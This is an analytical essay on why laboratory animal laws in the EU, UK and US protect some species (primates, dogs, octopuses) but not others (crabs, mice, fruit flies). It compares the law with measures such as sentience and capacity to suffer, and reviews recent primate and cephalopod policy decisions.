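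Genetic closeness seems to be a proxy in that sentence, because the committee links it to what chimpanzees are like. But it stands in for both the traits that make chimpanzees useful in research and the traits that make it seem wrong to keep them in cages. These can be unrelated. Chimpanzees were valuable for hepatitis C research because the virus can infect their livers, and almost no other animal catches it, but this isn't why caging them seems wrong.

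If chimpanzees are protected only because researchers don't need them, they could lose that protection if the need returns. In 2013, NIH announced plans to retire most of its chimpanzees but keep up to 50 for possible future research. The Scientist's *Research Chimps Being Retired* reports that the US Fish and Wildlife Service classed all chimpanzees in the country as endangered in June 2015. That November, NIH decided to retire its reserve group too. *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring* (Prada, 2026) explains that the need for experiments had fallen to practically nothing by then. NIH therefore never had to decide whether to protect chimpanzees it still badly wanted to use.

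Retiring the chimpanzees then took more than a decade. NIH has moved over 200 to Chimp Haven, a sanctuary in Louisiana, but in 2019 it judged others too frail to travel, including some at a remote site in Alamogordo, New Mexico. It reversed that decision for the Alamogordo chimpanzees in 2024 because many of their carers were about to retire and the contractor could not easily replace them, as ABC News' *Retired research chimps to be moved from New Mexico* reports. One elderly chimpanzee, Patricia, died on the journey, and the other 21 arrived safely, according to Lwiro Primate Fund's *Last Federal Research Chimpanzees Headed to Sanctuary*.

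On November 18, 2026, NIH announced that it would also move its last research chimpanzees from a centre in Bastrop, Texas. Prada reports that there are 33, while Lwiro Primate Fund reports 34. Many are between 30 and 50 years old. The transfers should begin in early 2027, and NIH says the timing will depend on the animals' health and social groups (Newsroom America, *NIH to Move Last Remaining Owned Chimpanzees from Texas Center*, 2026). The move carries risks, which officials are now weighing against the benefits to the chimpanzees themselves.

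### Decisions about monkeys in 2025 and 2026

Governments have since begun to reconsider research on monkeys. Their officials have talked mostly about money, policy and alternative methods, and very little about what monkeys can feel or think.

In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told its staff to stop all monkey research by the end of the year. The order affected studies with about 200 macaques, mainly on infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis, according to Scientific American's *CDC to End Monkey Research Program*. Sam Beyda, the agency's deputy chief of staff, gave the order and said he was acting under the authority of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. (The Washington Times, 2025). A CDC spokesperson cited the administration's priorities and a wish to use non-animal methods "whenever feasible" (Fierce Biotech, *CDC instructs researchers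 to end all monkey studies by year-end*). Deborah Fuller, who directs a primate centre in Washington state, called the decision "a huge loss for the HIV field". The programme has since closed, according to The Transmitter's *What if nonhuman primate research goes away?* (2026).

The Oregon National Primate Research Center, which has about 4,500 monkeys, had a less drastic outcome. In February 2026, the board of its host, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), agreed to discuss NIH's proposal to turn the centre into a sanctuary. On July 27, the board voted instead to shrink the colony, stop selling monkeys to other institutions and concentrate on alternative methods, so some earlier reports of a sanctuary are out of date. Projects that already have funding can finish, and the centre can continue research that nobody else can do, according to The Transmitter's *Oregon primate research center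 to downsize monkey colony, pivot to non-animal models*.

OHSU gave up on the sanctuary mainly because of money. Its negotiators said a sanctuary would need 17 to 40 years of funding from Congress, which they thought too uncertain (Templeton, 2026, *OHSU board greenlights plan for fewer monkeys in research, investments in alternatives*). "The costs to run the center do not disappear when the science stops," said the university's president, Shereef Elnahal. Consultants had estimated that a sanctuary would cost at least $220 million over eight years, compared with about $50 million for selling off animals and shrinking the centre by 70% (OPB, 2026). Elnahal also mentioned the risk that Oregon's legislature would close the centre.

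The plan's effect on the monkeys depends on where they are sent. Selling them to other laboratories would shrink the colony in Oregon without sparing them further experiments. A sanctuary would spare them those experiments, and Elnahal says outside sanctuaries charge much less than it costs to keep retired monkeys at the centre. The board has not set a target size for the colony or a deadline. Christopher Kroenke, a neuroscientist at the centre, doubts that "unique" research is easy to identify, since scientists who win NIH grants rarely propose work that others could do just as well.

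At the July meeting, Adrian Miller, a graduate nursing student attending as a member of the public, told the board that monkeys, unlike human subjects, can't decide whether to accept the risks of research.

Dutch politicians ordered a phase-out of funding for primate research and then cancelled it. The Biomedical Primate Research Centre in Rijswijk keeps about 1,000 macaques and mostly studies infectious diseases, but also Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. In October 2025, the Dutch parliament passed a budget that would have moved all of the centre's primate research funding, about €10 million a year, to non-animal research by 2030. EARA points out that senators could vote only on the whole budget, so their votes are weak evidence of their views on primate research.

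A general election took place the next day. After much lobbying by the centre, the new House of Representatives voted in March 2026 to reverse the phase-out, and the Senate confirmed this on June 30, according to Schenkman (2026), in *Dutch primate center awaits October animal research debate*. The science minister, Rianne Letschert, justified the reversal by writing that animal-free methods could not yet adequately replace the research on monkeys. The centre can continue its 120 to 150 primate studies a year, but by 2030 it must spend 30% of its government funding on developing non-animal methods, up from 17%. Its director, Merel Langelaar, said it now depends completely on "the politics and elections".

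## Which species the law protects, and how each measure would change that

Elections can decide whether a primate centre keeps its funding, but the laws governing each experiment change much more slowly. These laws differ in which species they protect. In the EU, a scientist needs approval for a painful experiment on a mouse or an octopus. In the US, national welfare rules don't require review of either experiment at a laboratory that receives no federal money, although they usually would for the same experiment on a hamster.

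The Humane Research Trust, a British charity, points out that scientists can still experiment on a legally "protected" animal, but the law regulates its use. Somebody has to approve the experiment, and the animal should normally get pain relief if the procedure would hurt.

### The reasons in the EU's law

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) covers all living non-human vertebrates and all living cephalopods. It opens with 56 recitals that give the legislators' reasons, followed by the binding articles.

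The Directive includes cephalopods because, according to Recital 8, there is scientific evidence that they can experience pain, suffering, distress and lasting harm. This reason does not depend on kinship with humans. Recital 12 adds that animals have "an intrinsic value which must be respected" and that people should always treat them as sentient creatures, which comes close to saying that animals have moral status.

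The reasons for protecting primates are more mixed. Recital 17 cites their genetic proximity to humans and their highly developed social skills, which make it hard to meet their behavioural, environmental and social needs in a laboratory. Genetic proximity seems to be a proxy here, since the difficulty lies in what monkeys need, but someone who thinks shared genes matter in themselves could also accept the wording. The recital also cites public concern, but not a greater capacity for pain, a reason the European Commission gives in its later statistical summary.

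Under Article 8, scientists may use primates only for basic research, for conserving primate species, or for work on debilitating or potentially fatal human conditions. They must also show that no other species would do. Most brain recording in macaques is basic research, so scientists don't have to connect it to a disease. Each year, inspectors must visit every laboratory that uses primates, but only a third of laboratories overall. Authorities must review every primate project after it ends.

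The Directive bars experiments on great apes, which recital 18 describes as the species closest to humans, with the most advanced social and behavioural skills. A country can ask for an exception to conserve the species or to respond to an unexpected outbreak of a serious human disease, but it cannot get one for basic research.

### Where these principles conflict

Under Article 13, scientists choosing between procedures that would all give satisfactory results should use the fewest animals, use animals with the lowest capacity to experience pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm, and cause the least harm. The article doesn't specify what to do when these aims conflict.

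Suppose again that a laboratory could answer a question with either 2 macaques or 200 mice. If it had to use the fewest animals, it would use the macaques. If it had to use the species with the lowest capacity to suffer, it would probably use the mice, though published estimates suggest the difference is small. If the procedure is equally long and severe for both species, the mice could suffer tens of times as much in total, so a laboratory that had to cause the least harm would also use the macaques.

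Article 8 requires scientists to use the mice, because they may not use a primate if another species would do. The rule can therefore require the option that causes more suffering. If an experiment needs only one animal and either a marmoset or a pig would do, the scientist must use the pig, although it may suffer just as much.

An animal with a lower capacity to suffer may still suffer more in a particular experiment than one with a higher capacity. Vets know far more about relieving pain in mice than in zebrafish, so a mouse with good pain relief could suffer less than a zebrafish with none.

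Under Recital 13, experiments should use species with the lowest capacity to suffer that are also "optimal for extrapolation into target species". The target species in brain research is usually humans, so these two criteria conflict in the case of monkeys, and legislators left scientists and regulators to resolve the conflict.

The same default limit applies to every species the Directive covers, from mice to macaques. Countries must forbid procedures that cause severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to last and can't be relieved, though they can make exceptions for unusual scientific reasons. Of the Directive's rules, this one best fits the view that equal suffering counts equally.

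### Britain and the missing crabs

Britain's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* also covers living vertebrates and cephalopods. Ministers added the common octopus in 1993, after considering evidence about its nervous system and its potential to suffer, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Octopus*. The Act did not cover squid, cuttlefish, nautiluses or other octopuses until 2013.

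This extension came through *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012*, which brought British law into line with the EU's. The same regulations narrowed protection for unborn mammals by starting it two thirds of the way through gestation instead of halfway.

In Britain, researchers who want to use primates, cats, dogs or horses must show that no other species would suit the work. EU law requires this for primates but not for cats, dogs or horses as such.

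Neither law covers crabs, lobsters or other decapod crustaceans. This is particularly odd in Britain, because Parliament recognised decapods as sentient in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, after the LSE review of the evidence. But the Act mainly created a committee to report on whether ministers have considered animals' welfare when making policy. It didn't change the law on experiments, so a scientist can still operate on a live crab without the licence needed for an octopus.

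British ministers could correct this fairly easily, because the 1986 Act lets them add invertebrates by order. The version in force in May 2026 still left out decapods. Change would be harder in the EU, which would need new legislation to add crabs. The Commission can update the Directive's annexes, as it did in 2024 for standards of housing and killing, but the list of covered animals is in the main text. The Commission's original 2008 proposal included decapods, but the final Directive left them out.

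### Why a laboratory mouse is not an "animal" in American law

The Animal Welfare Act, one of two main sets of US rules, can apply to private laboratories as well as those with federal funding. Its definition of "animal", in govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture § 2132*, lists dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits, and allows the agriculture secretary to add other warm-blooded animals. It leaves out zebrafish and octopuses because they are not warm-blooded. It also excludes birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus* that were bred for research.

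The Act excludes mice based on their genus, regardless of what their minds are like. It can cover a deer mouse, which belongs to a different genus, but it excludes a xenocortical mouse even though human tissue makes up most of its cortex.

Congress passed the Act in 1966, after reports that dealers were stealing pet dogs and selling them to laboratories. Until 1970, its stated aims mentioned only cats and dogs. The agriculture secretary, who could decide which warm-blooded animals the Act covered, later left out rats, mice and birds, according to the Federal Register (1999), the US government's official journal. Campaigners petitioned to have them included. Paulus-Jagric (2005), in *Laboratory Animals*, describes a debate that lasted nearly forty years and involved all three branches of government.

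In 2002, Congress wrote the exclusion into the Act itself. It also requested a report on how many rats, mice and birds laboratories used, what it would cost to cover them, how much more money inspectors would need and how to reduce the burden on laboratories. Congress did not ask how much the animals suffered. Cost is a legitimate concern in writing a law, but it is no reason to think that a mouse matters less than a hamster.

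The second set of rules, the Public Health Service policy, covers "any live, vertebrate animal", including mice, rats and fish. It applies to research funded by NIH and several other federal agencies. A committee at the institution reviews the experiments. The strongest national protection for a laboratory mouse therefore depends on who funds the research.

Nobody knows how many mice and rats American laboratories use each year, because institutions with federal funding report only their average daily stock to NIH. NIH asks in its *Request for Information on Feasibility of Annual Reporting of Live Vertebrate Animal* (2026) whether these institutions could report yearly totals for each species, along with levels of pain and distress. Comments are due December 21, 2026.

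### The delay over octopuses

American researchers can use octopuses without review under either set of rules. The Public Health Service policy still applies only to vertebrates. NIH does expect institutions to treat all their animals humanely, and its reading list on cephalopods includes Robyn Crook's study of pain in octopuses.

In September 2023, NIH proposed that a committee should approve its cephalopod experiments in advance. The Transmitter reports that Crook and several other experienced cephalopod researchers largely supported the idea. The proposal did not cover flies or worms.

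COGR, an association of American research universities, objected, partly because scientists know so little about cephalopods' bodies and behaviour. It wanted NIH to offer suggestions for institutions to consider, instead of guidance on applying the government's welfare principles.

Congress, by contrast, used its 2026 spending law to encourage NIH to write guidance and to include cephalopods in the policy's definition of "animal". On September 1, Senators Cory Booker and Sheldon Whitehouse urged NIH to act quickly. They complained that the 2023 proposal did not require scientists to justify using cephalopods when applying for grants, or institutions to report failures in the animals' care (Office of Senator Booker, 2026).

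On November 20, 2026, NIH announced that it would delay final guidance on the welfare of laboratory cephalopods until there were better standards of care and a new edition of the main American guide to laboratory animals. The agency had received 75 comments and found gaps in what scientists know about cephalopods' needs, pain and humane killing. *NIH Holds Off on Final Welfare Guidance for Laboratory Cephalopods* (2026), an article on the advocacy site DefendAnimals.net, reports that NIH encourages committees to review cephalopod studies but leaves the decision to them.

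Gaps in knowledge are a poor reason not to require a review. Even when too little is known to set a precise tank size or dose of anaesthetic, a committee could at least ask what the researchers plan to do about pain. The burden would also be small, since in August 2026 NIH was funding only 13 projects with live cephalopods, of which 11 were active.

### The four measures compared with the law

The four measures do not come with legal thresholds, so comparing them with the law requires choosing some. Below, "strong" legal protection means a ban with narrow exceptions, or a rule that scientists must show that no other species would do. "Weak" means somebody must review the experiment and consider the animal's pain. "None" means national laboratory welfare rules require no such review.

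For the four measures, these are the thresholds:

| Measure | Strong protection | Weak protection | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic similarity, by ancestry | Shared an ancestor with humans within 50 million years | 50 to 500 million years | More than 500 million years |
| Sentience | Strong or very strong evidence | Limited or moderate evidence | No credible evidence |
| Capacity to suffer | Welfare range at least 0.3 of a human's | 0.05 to 0.3 | Below 0.05 |
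| Cognitive complexity | Kagan's top two levels | His next two levels | His lowest level |

Some of the table's entries are rough because neither source covers every species. Rethink Priorities' revised estimates cover farmed animals, so the pig's 0.44 is used for all four mammals, the carp's 0.24 for the zebrafish, the shrimp's 0.27 for the crab and the black soldier fly's 0.073 for the fruit fly. The octopus has its own estimate, 0.27. Shelly Kagan's tentative list of levels doesn't include macaques, mice or crabs, so the table puts macaques at least level with dogs, mice with squirrels and crabs with insects.

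| Animal | Genetic similarity | Sentience | Capacity to suffer | Cognitive complexity | EU law | UK law | US national rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Macaque | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Mouse | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak with federal funding, otherwise none |
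| Dog | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Zebrafish | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak with federal funding, otherwise none |
| Octopus | None | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak | None |
| Crab | None | Strong | Weak | None | None | None | None |
| Fruit fly | None | Weak | Weak | None | None | None | None |

The US entry for chimpanzees reflects their endangered status and NIH's refusal to fund invasive research on them, which PolicyRisk's *Chimp Check* (2026) describes. Macaques get a lower US rating because the national rules, unlike Britain's and the EU's, have no special test for choosing a primate over another species.

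EU law matches the ranking by ancestry for every animal except the octopus. That doesn't prove that legislators cared about ancestry for its own sake, because vertebrates are both our closer relatives and the animals in which pain has been studied longest. A law based on sentience could easily have protected the same animals. The octopus helps distinguish the two reasons because it is only distantly related to us, and the EU protected it because of evidence that it can suffer.

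### What would change most

Protection would change most for crabs. A law based on sentience would move them from no protection in any of the three places to strong protection, because the LSE review found strong evidence that true crabs are sentient. A law based on cognitive complexity would leave them unprotected if they belong with insects on Kagan's list.

The octopus would gain almost as much in the US, where it would go from no protection to strong protection if the law were based on either sentience or cognitive complexity. Basing the law on genetic similarity would remove the protection the octopus already has in Europe.

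The change for mice would affect far more animals. Mice would move from weak to strong protection in Europe if the law were based on either sentience or capacity to suffer.

Strong protection for mice could not work quite as it now does for monkeys. A scientist can often satisfy the present test by using a mouse instead of a macaque. If fish, crabs and all mammals had the same protection, that switch would not in itself be an improvement. The scientist would have to show that cells, computer models, human volunteers or animals less likely to be sentient could not answer the research question.

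Dogs would gain strong protection in the EU under every measure except genetic similarity. Fruit flies would gain only weak protection, but this could be the most disruptive change, because many laboratories that now need no approval would have to apply for it. A sensible rule for flies would probably require approval for methods or whole projects rather than a count of individual flies.

### Moving one threshold

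Some of these results depend heavily on where the lines fall. Suppose the threshold for strong protection based on capacity to suffer were 0.25 instead of 0.3, with everything else unchanged:

| Welfare range needed for strong protection | Animals that qualify |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | Chimpanzee and macaque, if their ranges are wider than a pig's |
| 0.3 | Chimpanzee, macaque, mouse and dog |
| 0.25 | The same four, plus octopus and crab |
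| 0.2 | All of these, plus zebrafish |

Lowering the threshold by 0.05 would give strong protection to two invertebrates, but not to the zebrafish, whose stand-in has an estimated welfare range of 0.24. Nobody can measure welfare ranges precisely enough to justify treating 0.24 and 0.27 differently.

Whether a species is protected depends as much on the choice of estimates as on the threshold. In Rethink Priorities' first set, the shrimp's figure was 0.031, so the crab would have had no protection. Legislators could therefore choose the older or newer figures according to whether they wanted to protect crabs.

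The table is more stable for mammals and for sentience. Mice and dogs stay in the top group at any threshold up to 0.44 on the revised estimates, and there is little doubt that either can feel. The position of fruit flies is less secure. They meet six of the eight criteria for sentience, so a law that counted criteria would give them strong protection, but one that required evidence that injured animals choose painkillers would exclude both flies and crabs.

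### Dogs, cats and other favourites

British law treats dogs much as a ranking by cognitive complexity would, but this seems to be a coincidence. Pigs are level with dogs on Kagan's list and have the same claim to protection under the other three measures. Yet a British scientist can use a pig without showing that no other species would do, and may have to choose a pig to spare a dog, which would shift the suffering to an animal with an equal claim.

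The special protection of cats and horses is hard to explain too. Both are sentient and can suffer a great deal, but so can rats. Neither is closer to humans by ancestry than rats are, and the horse's protection doesn't depend on its having an unusually complex mind.

The European Union favours dogs and cats in smaller ways. Laboratories must give each dog, cat and primate an identity mark and keep a file from birth on its health, social life and experiments. The stated purpose is to meet each animal's individual needs. Rats also have individual needs, but keeping a file on every rat and mouse would require a lot of paperwork.

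The Directive also suggests that countries let families adopt dogs and cats after experiments, citing strong public concern about what happens to them. Attachment to these animals also continues to produce new proposals in the US, which would probably not advance as far if they covered rats. Rise for Animals' *Animal Research News Roundup* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's "Beagle Bill" advanced in October.

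People's attachment to dogs can justify some special rules. Stealing a family's dog for an experiment wrongs the family. Taxpayers also fund public research and can reasonably ask legislators to respect their strongest objections to it. But these reasons concern people, and they don't show that a beagle born in a breeding centre, which has never been a pet, has a higher moral status than a rat born in the same building.

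A better argument is that people have bred dogs to trust and depend on them, and using that trust to hold a dog still for surgery is a kind of betrayal. But laboratory mice depend on people too, and a rat that has learned to come to a technician's hand shows something like trust. If trust or dependence is the reason for the protection, it shouldn't be limited to the animals people keep as pets.

Familiarity may also give people better evidence of what dogs feel. Anyone who lives with a dog learns to recognise its fear and pleasure, while few people learn to recognise these in a mouse. That makes it easier to believe that dogs suffer, but there is already plenty of evidence that mice do too.

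### Are biological classes easier to enforce?

The most practical objection to rewriting these laws is that an inspector who can recognise an octopus has no way to measure its capacity to suffer. When the law uses biological classes, scientists know in advance whether they need approval. A test based on mental capacities could change with every new experiment, and laboratories and campaigners would argue over which results to believe. Those arguments could be hard to settle when estimates are as close as those for the zebrafish and the crab.

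This is a strong objection to asking inspectors to judge each animal's mind from scratch, but a much weaker one to using evidence about minds to decide which classes the law should name. EU legislators, for example, included cephalopods because of the evidence that they can suffer, but an inspector only has to check whether the animal is a cephalopod.

EU regulators already have to make judgments about suffering. They classify the severity of each procedure, compare the harm with the expected benefits and consider which animals have the lowest capacity to suffer. Knowing the species isn't enough to make these judgments, because two experiments on the same species can differ enormously. Better guidance on comparing species would make the judgments easier.

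Biological classes can also be arbitrary. The EU's special rules for primates cover the mouse lemur, a Madagascan animal that weighs about as much as a few mice and whose ancestors separated from ours long before a macaque's did. It may deserve those rules, but nobody knows whether it suffers more than a rat. The American rules treat a laboratory mouse differently from a deer mouse because they belong to different genera. Both boundaries are easy to enforce, but that doesn't make either a good account of what people owe the animals.

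A named list works best if officials can revise it without a new law. British ministers have that power, and they used it to add the common octopus more than thirty years ago. They could add crabs in the same way, and inspectors would recognise a crab as easily as an octopus.
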